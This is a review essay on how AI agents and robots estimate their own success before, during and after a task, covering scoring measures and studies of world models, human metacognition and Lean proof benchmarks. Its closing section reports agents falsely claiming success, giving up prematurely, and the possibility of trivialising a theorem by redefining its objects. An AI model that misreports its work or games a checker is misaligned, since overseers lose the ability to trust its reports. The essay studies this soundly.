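# Predicting One's Own Failure in Advance versus Detecting It Afterwards

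## What an agent can judge about its own success, when, and how the judgement is scored

In research on artificial agents, self-assessment is an agent's estimate of its own success at a task. The agent may be a robot, or a program that uses a large language model to do multi-step work with tools such as a file editor or a command line. It can make the estimate before it starts, to help people decide whether to assign the task; while it works, to help them decide whether to interrupt; or after it stops, to help them decide whether to accept the result. An early warning leaves more time to prevent harm but has less evidence behind it than a late one. Researchers have to test how far either can be trusted, and most of the experiments on language-model agents and general-purpose robot controllers date from 2025 and 2026.

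*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical coding task, in which an agent had to add support for a new dark-mode policy to qutebrowser, a web browser. The judge, meaning whatever produces the estimate, was first asked for the chance of success before the work began. It had the written request and could read the project's files and their history, but could not run or change anything. It estimated a 45% chance of success. The biggest risk it named was that the agent would need the exact name of a setting in Chromium, the software underneath, and would have no reference to look it up in. A judge asked partway through such a task also has the agent's commands, edits and reasoning so far, and a judge asked afterwards has the finished patch. The judge that read the finished patch in this case found the logic sound and gave it an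 82% chance of success, but the patch failed.

In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) instructed a real robot arm to put a mushroom on a plate. The arm was controlled by a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a verbal instruction into movements. Before the arm moves, the only information available is the instruction and a view of the table. During the attempt, there are also new images, the movement commands and the network's internal activity, and in one run these showed that the gripper was about to miss the mushroom and hit the table. Once the arm has stopped, a camera can usually show whether the mushroom is on the plate. It is harder to see whether a finished software patch is correct, so success is much easier to judge afterwards in some tasks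 than in others.

### Three moments

*Can You Do This?* (Frasca, Krause and colleagues, 2020) divides a robot's self-assessment into a priori, in situ and a posteriori stages, following a programme announcement from the US Office of Naval Research. In the paper's account, self-assessment before the task helps to settle what the robot should do and which role it should take in a team. For this, the robot needs the effects of each action, the conditions that must hold at the start and throughout, and probabilities for all of them. During the task, the robot reports progress and departures from the plan. It must keep track of what it has done, monitor its surroundings and assess the remaining steps, for which it can reuse the methods behind the a priori estimate. After the task, the robot needs a record of its actions to work out what happened, why, and what would have worked better.

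Their demonstration used a Nao, a small humanoid robot, and a dance of seven steps. When asked beforehand for the probability that it could dance, the robot said 0.9, a figure the researchers had entered. Without a stored figure, the program would have multiplied the probabilities of the steps; seven steps at 0.95 each give about 0.70. When paused halfway, the robot could name its current, previous and next step, but the program would still have returned 0.9 because it did not account for completed steps. After the dance, the answer was 0.91667. Treating the initial 0.9 as the record of five past attempts and adding one success gives exactly that number (5.5 out of 6).

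That last figure is the chance that the robot can dance next time. The program determines separately whether the robot has just danced, by checking that the intended effects hold. Research on language-model agents is mostly about whether the attempt that has just ended succeeded, and from here on "judgement after the attempt" means a judgement of that.

Kaddour and colleagues put all three moments into one quantity, P(IS), "probability that I succeed", on the model of the older P(IK), the probability that a model knows the answer to a question:

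$$P(\mathrm{IS}) = P(\text{agent}_M \text{ succeeds on } t \mid \mathcal{I})$$

Here $t$ is the task, $M$ is the underlying model and $\mathcal{I}$ is the information state, meaning everything the judge has when it gives its estimate. Only $\mathcal{I}$ changes between judgements made before, during and after the attempt. Before the attempt, it contains the request and the project's files. During the attempt, it also contains the steps so far. Afterwards, in their set-up, it contains the finished patch but not the record of how the agent produced it.

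A 0.6 probability of success can mean different things before and after an attempt. An agent often succeeds at a task on one run and fails on the next, so even a perfect judge may have to answer 0.6 before the attempt. Afterwards, a judge with complete evidence would answer 0 or 1, so an answer of 0.6 reflects only the evidence the judge is missing.

### Three questions that sound alike

"Can you do this?" has at least two meanings. One is whether the task is feasible, meaning that anyone could do it with the tools, information and surroundings available. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (Chen, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that must recover eleven records when only five ever existed, which no amount of skill would make possible. The paper also counts a task as infeasible when its requirements conflict or leave too much open, so the label covers some tasks that an agent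 could finish by guessing but shouldn't.

The other meaning is the probability that this particular agent will succeed. Feasibility depends only on the task, as Chen and colleagues stress, but success also depends on the agent. An agent may fail nine times in ten to fix a hard but feasible bug. If it reports that the bug is fixable, it is right, but a manager who takes that as a promise to fix it will usually be wrong. Frasca's robot distinguished the two by answering yes when asked whether it knew how to dance and 0.9 when asked how likely it was to succeed.

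An agent can also judge whether its current attempt has succeeded, and it can get this wrong even on a task that it was right to accept and likely to complete. In *From Language to Action* (2026), a language model controls a simulated robot and calls a tool to declare the task finished. The researchers then compare the model's judgement of what it has achieved with the state of the simulated world.

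An agent cannot always judge feasibility before a task and leave only verification for afterwards, because some obstacles come to light only during the work. Chen and colleagues built tasks of this kind. For example, a shop assistant agent reads an order and finds a conflict over who owns it. The agent was right to start, but it has to stop once it has read the record.

### Who does the judging

In this literature, an agent's success may be judged by the agent itself or by a second agent. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) has a language model write a confidence from 0 to 100 next to every action. This number is meant to track the probability that the whole attempt will succeed given the history so far, which is P(IS) with the history as $\mathcal{I}$. Kaddour and colleagues instead use a second agent on the same underlying model, with different instructions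 and read-only access to the files. This judge has the same abilities as the worker, but it isn't partway through carrying out a plan and may never have seen the worker's reasoning.

For robots, the judge is usually a separate failure detector, a program that scores an attempt for signs of failure and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Podolinsky and colleagues' detector is a small network, about 0.2% of the size of the robot's controller, that takes the controller's internal activity as input. If such a detector works, that activity carries information about the coming failure, but the controller may not use the information or be able to report it.

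### Scoring the estimates

Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks once each and states its chance of success before each attempt. The numbers below are invented. The last column is for a second estimator that always outputs 0.4.

| Task | Stated probability | Outcome | Squared error | Squared error of a constant 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | success | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.9 | success | 0.01 | 0.36 |
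| 3 | 0.9 | success | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.9 | failure | 0.81 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.7 | success | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| 6 | 0.7 | failure | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| 7 | 0.7 | failure | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| 8 | 0.5 | failure | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 9 | 0.5 | failure | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.5 | failure | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Mean | 0.72 | 0.4 | 0.266 | 0.24 |

Four attempts in ten succeed, so the base rate is 0.4. The agent's mean estimate is 0.72. Overconfidence is the difference, 0.32.

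Discrimination is the ability to rank successes above failures, regardless of the estimates' exact values. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the probability that a random success received a higher estimate than a random failure, counting ties as half. Four successes and six failures make 24 pairs. Each of the three successes at 0.9 ranks above five failures and ties with one, for 5.5 points. The success at 0.7 ranks above three failures, ties with two and ranks below one, for 4 points. The total is 20.5 out of 24, or about 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A failure detector gives high scores to failures, so the same calculation applies with the roles swapped.

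Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. To measure it, researchers sort the estimates into bins (Hathidara uses ten of equal width) and find the gap between the mean estimate and the success rate in each. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of attempts in each bin. At 0.9 the agent succeeded three times in four, a gap of 0.15. At 0.7 it succeeded once in three, a gap of 0.37, and at 0.5 it never succeeded, a gap of 0.5. The weighted average is 0.32. This equals the overconfidence figure because the estimates were too high in every bin. If they had been too low in some bins, the errors would have partly cancelled in the overconfidence figure but not in the ECE.

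The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, with success as 1 and failure as 0. Lower is better, and here it is 0.266. Its merit is that it rewards honesty. If the true chance is $p$ and the agent states $c$, the expected penalty is

$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = p(1-p) + (c-p)^2,$$

which is smallest when $c = p$. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule, and Hathidara uses the Brier score as a training reward for that reason. The term $p(1-p)$ is uncertainty that no choice of $c$ can remove.

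A rival estimator that always gives 0.4 has no overconfidence and an ECE of exactly zero, because 40% of the attempts succeed. Its Brier score is $0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.24$, better than the agent's. Medical researchers use this same figure, the base rate times one minus the base rate, as a reference value for the Brier score, as in *Validating and updating a risk model for pneumonia*. But the rival's AUROC is 0.5, because every pair of tasks is tied. Someone with time for only four of the ten tasks would get three successes by following the agent's highest estimates. With the constant estimate, they would have to pick four at random and would average 1.6 successes.

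Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor discrimination. Reading the agent's 0.9 as 0.75, its 0.7 as 0.33 and its 0.5 as 0 lowers the ECE on these ten attempts to zero and the Brier score to 0.14, without changing the ranking. On new tasks, the correction would hold only as far as they resembled the old ones. But if an agent gives every task the same probability, no relabelling can produce a ranking. Discrimination is therefore the harder quality to obtain for deciding which tasks to give an agent, though a rule such as "hand over below 50%" also needs calibration.

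An estimator can have a high AUROC without being able to tell which attempts at a task will fail. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two programming tasks that the same agent attempted ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. If an estimator scores every run with its task's failure rate, 0.1 or 0.9, the pooled AUROC, calculated over all twenty runs, is 0.900. The within-task AUROC, which compares only successes and failures at the same task, is 0.500 for each task because all ten runs have the same score. Such an estimator is good for choosing between the tasks but useless for deciding whether to interrupt a run in progress. A claim that an estimator recognises failing attempts therefore needs to be supported by the within-task AUROC.

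### Prediction or detection

Papers use both "failure prediction" and "failure detection" for a warning given partway through an attempt. *SAFE* (2025) uses "failure detection" for a program that reads a robot controller's internal activity and may raise an alarm before anything has visibly gone wrong. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) estimate the final outcome from the attempt so far and call this prediction, but they also report a "detection time". *ActProbe* (2026) has "early failure detection" in its subtitle, and its alerts precede any visible failure. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024), by contrast, explicitly aims to detect failures as they occur rather than predict them.

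The confusion arises partly because "failure" can mean either a mistake, such as a robot dropping a pot, or an outcome, where the attempt ends with the task undone. An alarm raised after the mistake but before the attempt ends detects the first and predicts the second, so both "detection" and "prediction" are correct names for it. Engineers of dependable computer systems adopted separate words long ago. In the scheme Salfner (2010) presents in *Proactive Fault Management*, a fault inside the system can become an error, and an error can become a failure that is visible from outside. Online failure prediction means using data from the running system to spot situations that will probably lead to a failure. Robotics papers seldom use separate words, though *VLA-Scope* (2026) distinguishes monitors that flag the steps before a logged failure event from its own, which estimates the eventual outcome.

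From here on, judgements are named for when they are made, even if the original paper uses a different term. A judgement before the attempt is an estimate made before the agent acts, based only on the task and its setting. A judgement during the attempt is one that uses part of an unfinished attempt, even if it is made at the first step and is about the last.

AUROC alone doesn't show whether an alarm comes before the mistake. *SAFE* computes AUROC from the highest score in the whole attempt, so an alarm after the pot has fallen counts as much as one before, and detection time has to be reported separately. For each failed attempt, Podolinsky and colleagues mark the failure onset, when the robot makes an obvious mistake or stalls so badly that someone has to intervene. They then calculate the share of failures in which the alarm comes no later than the onset. If a detector flags nine of ten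 failures, three by the onset and six after it, its detection rate is 0.9 and its early detection rate is 0.3.

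## The case for judging before acting

Only a judgement made before an agent's first action can save all the time and money a doomed attempt would use and prevent the harm its first steps would do. It also leaves time for a person to give the whole task to someone else. An alarm during the attempt, even one that sounds before a mistake, comes after the agent has spent some time and money and may have done something irreversible, such as deleting a file or driving into a crater.

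Engineers who build such judgements into an agent often think of it as a subordinate. In *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right*, Israelsen and Ahmed (2018) survey ways to adjust people's trust in machines. They argue that someone who delegates a job needs to know whether the agent can do it as intended much more than how the agent works inside. People can rely on an agent too much or leave a capable one idle, and an accurate forecast would reduce both errors.

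Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, add that methods for explaining a machine's decisions usually assume that the machine can do the task. Their running example is a self-driving truck that delivers doughnuts while a motorcycle gang tries to steal them. A human dispatcher knows little about the truck's software and cannot steer the truck, but can cancel a delivery before it starts.

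### Simulating the plan

Israelsen and colleagues developed Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, or FaMSeC, for the dispatcher. It separately rates how well the agent has understood the user's wishes, how accurate its model of the world is, how good its planning algorithm is, how acceptable the likely outcomes are, and how the agent has fared at similar tasks. The researchers have worked out detailed calculations for two of these, the planning algorithm and the outcomes. The outcome rating is the closest to an estimate of success.

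It starts from a Markov decision process, a mathematical model that lists the possible states of the world, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. The truck loses 100 points for each step on the road, loses 1,000 if the gang catches it and gains 1,000 when it arrives. A planning algorithm turns the model into a policy, a rule for what to do in every state. A computer then runs the policy many times inside the model, with chance events varying between runs, and records each run's total reward $z$. Someone must also choose $z^*$, the lowest total they would accept. If $z^*$ is zero, the truck has to arrive uncaught within ten steps.

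The score weighs the average excess over the threshold against the average shortfall below it:

$$\mathrm{UPM} = \int_{z^*}^{\infty} (z - z^*)\,\hat f(z)\,dz, \qquad \mathrm{LPM} = \int_{-\infty}^{z^*} (z^* - z)\,\hat f(z)\,dz$$

$$I_O = \frac{\mathrm{UPM}^k - \mathrm{LPM}^k}{\mathrm{UPM}^k + \mathrm{LPM}^k}$$

Here $\hat f$ is the distribution of totals in the simulated runs, UPM and LPM are the upper and lower partial moments, and $k$ sets how steeply the score changes around the midpoint. The examples below use $k = 1$. A score of 1 means every simulated run beat the threshold, −1 means every run fell short, and 0 means gains and losses balance.

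Suppose half the runs end at −5 and half at +25, with a threshold of zero. The average excess is 0.5 × 25 = 12.5, the average shortfall is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, and the score is 10/15, or about 0.67. The probability of an acceptable outcome is only 0.5, but the wins are much bigger than the losses. The score can also be near zero when most runs succeed. Suppose the truck arrives after four steps in 70% of runs, for a total of +600, and the gang catches it after three steps in the other 30%, for −1,300. The average excess is 420, the average shortfall is 390, and the score is about 0.04.

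So the outcome score isn't a probability of success. The researchers can get one by ignoring the sizes of the gains and losses and counting the runs on each side of the threshold. The score then becomes $2p - 1$, where $p$ is the share of acceptable runs. The truck in the last example gets a score of 0.4.

Israelsen and colleagues point out that a moderately good score can represent many small gains with a remote chance of a large loss. This weakness matters a good deal for the argument about irreversible harm. A 99% chance of gaining 10 and a 1% chance of losing 198 gives 0.67, the same score as the coin toss between −5 and +25. If the gains and losses are squared before averaging, the coin toss rises to 0.92 and the other gamble drops to −0.60. The researchers mention this variant but prefer the simpler one because ordinary users can understand average gains and losses more easily. The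 squared version is probably better for anyone who wants an advance judgement mainly to avoid disasters.

An agent can get a low score because its task is hard, even if it is good at its job. In 10,000 simulated deliveries on one map, the gang caught the truck slightly more often than the truck arrived, and the score was negative even though the truck was following the best possible policy. On a map with several escape routes, the score was much higher. But this easier map also produced a score of −1 when the planning algorithm had stopped before finding a good policy. A dispatcher who saw only the −1 could mistake a fault in the software for a difficult map. FaMSeC therefore rates the algorithm separately, by comparing the rewards it achieves with those expected from a trusted reference planner.

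### Using past experience, or asking

A robot without a model to simulate can compare its surroundings with places where it has already worked. Burghouts, Huizing and Neerincx (2020), in *Robotic self-assessment of competence*, use a neural network to turn each camera image into a list of numbers and find the most similar place in the robot's memory. The distance $D$ to that place gives the probability that the robot knows its surroundings:

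$$P(\text{known}) = e^{-D^2/S^2}$$

The researchers used a large collection of photographs of places to set the constant $S$ so that a typical pair of nearest neighbours, such as a park and a forest, gets a probability of about 0.5. If the probability is high enough, the robot reuses the verdict stored for the most similar place, competent or incompetent. Otherwise it asks a person and stores the answer.

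The test used images that a robot had recorded while driving through an office building, and the task was to find people in them. A person told the system that it was competent in the corridors, where people stood upright in plain view, and it applied that verdict to further corridors without prompting the person again. In a lab room, where desks and chairs hid people, it prompted the person again and was told it was incompetent. On a second pass along the same route, it needed no help. Because the test covered only one route, it doesn't show how often the verdicts would be right in a building the robot had never seen. The method also judges only the place, so an easy task and a hopeless one in the same corridor would need separate memories.

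With language models, a quicker way to predict failure is to ask the model. In the standard reference, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained language models to estimate P(IK), their chance of knowing an answer, before proposing one. To make the training data, the researchers had a model answer each question many times and counted how often it was right. The estimates were good on the kinds of question used in training and carried over in part to other kinds, though there they matched the actual rate of correct answers less closely. They also rose, as they should, when the researchers added a relevant document or a hint to the prompt.

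Kaddour's judge, which gave the dark-mode task a 45% chance, applies the same idea to agents. This is harder than predicting whether a model knows the capital of a country, which depends almost entirely on the model. Whether an agent finishes a coding task also depends on files it hasn't opened yet and on dozens of later decisions.

### Imagining the result of an action

Robots can also forecast the results of single actions. In EMERGE-Policy (Fang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a language model splits an instruction into smaller goals and calls other programs to pursue them. Before the robot acts, programs called "Imagination Skills" predict what a candidate action would lead to and what might go wrong. Others can check whether the conditions for a step hold before the robot takes it. The gains reported for the complete system also come from its planning, checking and recovery, so they don't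 measure how much the predictions contribute.

In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of imagining outcomes before acting. They used a world model, here a neural network that takes an image of the scene and a series of robot movements and generates a video of what would happen. At each decision, a vision-language-action model proposed four short series of movements, the world model generated a video for each, and a third network scored the videos. The robot then carried out the series whose video scored highest. On 90 simulated household tasks, this raised the success rate from 27.8% to 30.0% and shortened the average run from 349 steps to 345.

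The gain is real but small, and choosing between actions is easier than deciding whether to start. If all four proposals are hopeless, the robot still carries out the least bad one. To make it refuse, the designers would have to set a minimum score, which works only if scores mean the same thing across tasks. Also, from the second decision on, the robot is judging during the attempt rather than before it.

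### What people do with an advance report

A forecast is useful to a supervisor only if it changes what the supervisor does. Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, tested this with 155 people recruited online. Each participant had to get a simulated robot across a grid to a goal. They could steer it, let it drive itself, switch between the two at any time, or abort the task. Debris knocked the robot off course when it was driving itself, and driving into a crater ended the task. The map showed obstacles only near the robot and in areas it had already explored, so participants could not see whether the route was safe.

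Participants received no report before some groups of tasks. Before others, they saw a sentence above the map that rated the robot's confidence of reaching the goal on a five-step scale from "very bad" to "very good". For some participants, this rating was a real outcome assessment based on 100 simulated runs. For the rest, the researchers picked it at random. Some participants had a robot that followed its plan, and others had one that made a random move about half the time. Participants began each task with five bonus points and lost all five for a failure, three for aborting and a tenth of a point for each move they steered themselves, so letting the robot drive was a good choice only when it was likely to reach the goal.

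In a comparison covering 904 tasks, participants had significantly fewer failures with real reports than with none. The paper gives an effect size of 0.22 (Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1), but its own test statistic implies about 0.15. Participants also aborted more tasks when they had real reports, so some of the avoided failures may be tasks they gave up on. Giving up is still a benefit if a crater would have destroyed an expensive robot, but it isn't the same as getting more work done.

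The reports also led people to steer more themselves after a "bad" or "very bad" rating and leave more to the robot after a good one. They tended to do this whether or not the report was accurate, so inaccurate self-assessments would have misled them. Good driving raised participants' stated trust in the robot by a wide margin, but the real reports did not raise it significantly.

An earlier study put people in a position closer to the dispatcher's. *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2022) summarises an experiment in which 255 people decided whether to send out a doughnut truck on 40 deliveries. They could only approve or cancel each delivery. The penalty was heavy if a gang caught a truck they had approved, and light if they cancelled. Participants who saw ratings of the likely outcome, the planning algorithm or both scored clearly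 higher than those who saw neither, and took about as long to decide.

Together, the two experiments are decent evidence that people can use an advance forecast. Neither compared the forecast with a warning during the run, so they don't show whether it's better to warn people beforehand. Both also took place in small artificial worlds where the software could run simulations on an accurate model.

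### Stale forecasts and flattering models

The main objection to judging in advance is that the world may change after the forecast. For example, a road may close while the truck is under way. Conlon and colleagues acknowledge that in a longer or more complex task, a report can quickly go out of date and lead a person to push the robot beyond its limits.

Defenders can reply that the agent can forecast more than once. Israelsen and colleagues suggest repeating the outcome assessment during the run, for instance when events differ from what the agent's model predicted. The computation for each repetition is roughly proportional to the number of simulated runs times the number of steps in each, which is little on a grid but a lot if every step means generating video. Repeating the forecast does help when the surroundings have changed. But a repeated forecast is made during the attempt, so it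 can't prevent what the agent has already done.

Repeating the simulation helps much less when the model was wrong from the start. FaMSeC plans and forecasts with the same model, so an error in the model can affect both. Suppose the gang has begun to save fuel by waiting in ambush, a possibility that Israelsen and colleagues discuss, while the truck's model still assumes a chase. The planner may pick a road past the ambush, and every simulated run will make that road look safe until somebody corrects the model. The researchers accept that the agent's model of the task may be untrustworthy and propose checking its forecasts against real outcomes with the Brier score.

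For many robots, researchers now use learned world models instead of hand-built models of this kind. Learned models tend to make tasks look easier than they are. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), robot controllers attempted tasks such as putting a banana in a box, and made more progress in each of two world models than on the real robot. *DreamTrue* (2026) traces part of the problem to baseline world models that show failed grasps as completed tasks. A straight line fitted to those models' predictions gives a predicted success rate of about 9% for a controller that never succeeds. Further training on the effects of altered actions cut the average error in predicted success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points and removed nearly all of the overall bias.

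Tu and colleagues compared existing world models on successful and failed runs and found that the generated videos were less accurate for the failures, which are the runs a forecast needs to catch. They suggest this is because the training videos mostly show robots succeeding. Tu and colleagues' own model, also trained on deliberately disturbed movements, did almost as well on failed runs as on successful ones. Such improvements may not hold for every task, though. *WorldFailBench* (2026) tests whether world models reproduce the way robots really fail. On a real robot, one model's error in the stage at which failures occurred was about twice as large for sweeping up trash as for collecting clothes.

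### Average success and a single attempt

World models can look very good or rather poor depending on what they predict. They are usually tested on averages. *GigaWorld-1* (2026), for example, mainly measures how well the predicted success rates of several robot controllers correlate with their real ones. Tu and colleagues did extremely well by that standard. They tested six controllers in 90 sessions each, and the predicted success rates had a correlation of 0.983 with the real ones and were off by 2.4 percentage points on average.

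*Skeleton-Grounded Latent Action Model for Robot World Models* (2026) reports both kinds of accuracy for the same 105 attempts by seven controllers. The predicted success rates of the controllers were off by 4.8 points on average, which sounds respectable. For single attempts, the balanced accuracy (the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that the model got right) was 63%, where guessing would give 50%. The published percentages fit only one set of counts:

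| | World model predicted success | World model predicted failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real success | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Real failure | 7 | 89 | 96 |
| Total | 10 | 95 | 105 |

The world model predicted ten successes and there were nine, so its overall success rate was nearly correct. But only three of the ten predicted successes were real. The six successes it missed and the seven it wrongly predicted almost cancelled out in the average. Predicting failure every time would have been right on 96 attempts, four more than the world model, but would have identified none of the successes. With only nine successes in the sample, the exact percentages are uncertain, but there is a clear gap between the model's accuracy on the overall rate and its accuracy on individual attempts.

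In both tests, the researchers also gave the world model the movements that the robot had actually made and had it predict the outcome. Those movements can't be known before an attempt, because the robot chooses them in response to what it sees along the way. The tests therefore measure how well the model replays a known course of action, and a true forecast would probably be less accurate.

Whether an average success rate is enough depends on the decision. A factory choosing between six controllers can use an average that is off by two or three points. A dispatcher approving one delivery needs to know the chance of success on that map from that starting point. An overall average can hide this, because a controller that succeeds 60% of the time may almost always manage one task and almost never another. FaMSeC simulates the particular map and starting point, but it needs a trustworthy model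 of that map.

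## The case for checking after the attempt

An agent can check whether an attempt succeeded even if it can't reliably predict success. The finished work provides evidence that no forecast can use, because it reflects choices the agent hadn't yet made and obstacles it hadn't yet met. Waiting for that evidence can also be safer than it sounds, because much of what software agents produce does no harm until someone uses it. A patch can stay in a separate copy of the project, and a proof in a file, until it has passed a check. A failed attempt at such work wastes only time and money, and an agent that declines tasks in advance to avoid this waste also gives up the ones it would have completed.

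### Why checking can be easier than doing

Checking a completed Sudoku only requires confirming that each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes contains every digit once, while completing it can take a long search. *RLVE* (2025) describes a system that uses this difference to train language models on puzzles. Its programs mark Sudoku answers without containing a Sudoku solver. Nobody has proved that problems of this kind always need a long search, which is the P versus NP question. But anyone who has a check can solve the problem by proposing candidates and testing each one. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) therefore describes the gap between checking and doing as the work of searching.

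When an agent can check its work and try again, a low chance of success is less of a reason to decline. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of success on each attempt, the attempts are independent and the check is always correct. The chance of at least one success in ten attempts is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or about 89%.

Outside such puzzles, checking may be easier for other reasons. *The Future of Facts* (2026) compares a language model to a person who can't recall a name but can pick it out of a list. It is less obvious that reading a long argument is so much easier than writing one. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had three leading models of the time write proofs for recent competition problems. Mathematicians marked all 1,860 steps and found 58% correct. Each model then marked its own steps, and on nearly every problem the share it marked accurately was larger than the share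 it had written correctly.

A model that approved every step would agree with the mathematicians only on the steps it had got right, so its share of agreement would equal its share of correct steps. To do better, it only has to reject more wrong steps than correct ones. The weaker of the 29 verifiers in the study approved nearly every step, and they also tended to be worse at solving hard problems. The best, GPT-5, had a balanced accuracy of 87%. Checking a proof seems to be easier than writing one, but models that are weak at mathematics may be unable to do either.

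### People before and after an answer

Psychologists have compared people's confidence before and after they answer a question. Siedlecka, Paulewicz and Wierzchoń (2016), in *But I Was So Sure!*, gave 97 volunteers 20 seconds to work on each of 30 anagrams, then briefly showed them a word and asked whether it was the solution. Wrong words differed from the solution by only a letter or two. Volunteers rated their confidence on a four-step scale from "I am guessing" to "I am very confident". One group gave the rating after answering, another after seeing the word but before answering, and the third before seeing the word.

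The researchers analysed 86 people, leaving out ten who scored below 60% and one whose ratings never varied. They fitted a curve relating confidence to the chance of being right. Its slope is the increase in the log-odds of a correct answer for each step of confidence. The percentages below follow from their fitted values.

| When people rated their confidence | Slope | Correct when "guessing" | Correct when "very confident" |
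|---|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the word | 0.29 | 65% | 82% |
| After seeing the word, before answering | 0.40 | 65% | 86% |
| After answering | 0.63 | 53% | 88% |

Ratings separated right answers from wrong ones best when people gave them after answering. The most interesting comparison is with people who gave ratings after seeing the word but before answering, because both groups saw the same material. The evidence for that difference is weak, since it only just reached significance in a one-tailed test.

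These volunteers had at least worked on the anagram before they made a forecast. In *Metacognition about the past and future* (Fleming, Massoni and colleagues, 2016), participants made forecasts before seeing any of the coming trial. In each trial, two circles of dots appeared for 0.7 seconds, and participants chose the circle with more dots. The researchers adjusted the difference for each person to give about 71% correct answers, then kept it fixed for 200 trials. Participants stated their chance of being right after every trial and also before every fifth one, and a payment rule rewarded honest answers. For the 39 of 47 participants analysed, the AUROC of the forecasts was indistinguishable from 0.5, while ratings after the answer did significantly better.

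Much of this result follows from the design. If every trial is equally hard, the best forecast is the long-run success rate every time, which scores 0.5. Fleming and colleagues recognised this and used other measures, on which the later ratings also did better. However, people were overconfident both before and after answering, with no significant difference between the two.

Otomo and Kawachi (2026), in *Confidence–performance relationships in prospective and retrospective metacognition across local and global judgments*, varied how much information participants could use when rating their confidence. Participants saw six striped patches for a fifth of a second and decided whether one had a higher contrast than the rest. The analysis covers 26 of the 28 people recruited. Each completed 600 trials over two days, at a difficulty meant to give about 71% correct answers. On one day, they forecast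 their performance for five trials at a time and rated each answer after giving it. On the other, they forecast each trial separately and rated their answers afterwards in groups of five. They made all forecasts before the patches appeared and received no feedback.

When people rated an answer they had just given, a rise of one standard deviation in their confidence multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.82. When they looked back over five trials, the factor was 1.28. When they forecast their performance, it was 1.08 for a single trial and 1.03 for five, and neither differed significantly from 1, the value that indicates no relationship.

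So the advantage of looking back shrank when people judged several decisions together. An agent's attempt may contain hundreds of decisions, so the 1.28 is perhaps the closer comparison. The analysis also separated changes in one person's confidence from differences between people. Participants who were more confident on average scored higher, even when they gave their ratings in advance. Pooling everyone's ratings can therefore make forecasts look informative even when no individual can tell in advance which of their own trials will go well.

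Otomo and Kawachi think their results are compatible with a lack of information before the patches appear, rather than an inherent weakness of forecasting, but they don't claim to have established the cause. If the cause is a lack of information, we can't infer from the human results what learned agents will do. A coding agent can read the request and the project's files before it starts, and its tasks range from trivial to hopeless, so it has far more to base a forecast on than a person guessing about dots they haven't seen.

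People and language models also have different information after an attempt. People in these experiments couldn't check their answers, so they probably relied on internal signals, such as how quickly the answer came. Fleming and colleagues found that people were more confident in faster answers. A language model that reviews a finished patch may have no record of how the work went, but it may be able to run the patch, which gives much better evidence than a feeling of ease.

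### Proofs that agents can test

Software that checks mathematical proofs gives agents about the best evidence available of whether an attempt succeeded. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, and a small program called the kernel checks every logical step. *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) uses 341 theorems from 24 advanced sources, mostly lecture notes, whose statements experts wrote in Lean. Nine models had to prove them, with up to $200 of computation for each task. An agent ended its run by reporting the task as solved or unsolved.

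Of 2,969 final reports, 2,959 (99.7%) agreed with an independent grader, even though the agents failed in 1,369 of all 3,069 runs. All ten errors were claims of success for proofs that the grader rejected. The other 100 runs, 98 of them by one model, had no recorded report. Even if all 100 succeeded, fewer than one in 150 of the recorded claims of success were false.

The agents could test their work by running fragments of Lean code in a scratch window, or by building the complete solution and reading the error messages. Both methods showed whether Lean accepted a step, so an agent that claimed success was usually reporting a result it had already seen.

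The grader was stricter. It copied only the agent's proof files into a fresh workspace, then checked that they proved exactly the original statements, left the fixed definitions unchanged and used only permitted axioms. A second, independent kernel rechecked the accepted proofs. These precautions matter because an agent skilled in Lean can make a theorem trivial by redefining the objects in it. The agent's own successful build was therefore strong evidence of success, but not a guarantee.

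Arnal and colleagues also ran the agents without the scratch window and the build. On a sample of 72 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 43 or 44 solved with all its tools to 4, and Gemini 3.7 Flash fell from between 36 and 38 to 1. This experiment counted solved tasks, so it doesn't measure how accurate the agents' reports would have been without the tools. But it shows that checking was a large part of doing the task for these agents. They wrote something, tested it and corrected it, often hundreds of times.

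The benchmark also gives an idea of what agents lose by giving up. Some tried to report a task as unsolved after using very little of their budget, so the researchers rejected most such reports until the agent had used a tenth of it. This forced 835 runs to continue, and 118 of them, about one in seven, ended in a proof that passed the grader. The rule accounted for 41 of the 179 tasks that Gemini 3.7 Flash solved. These agents gave up after starting, but declining in advance can lose solvable tasks in the same way.

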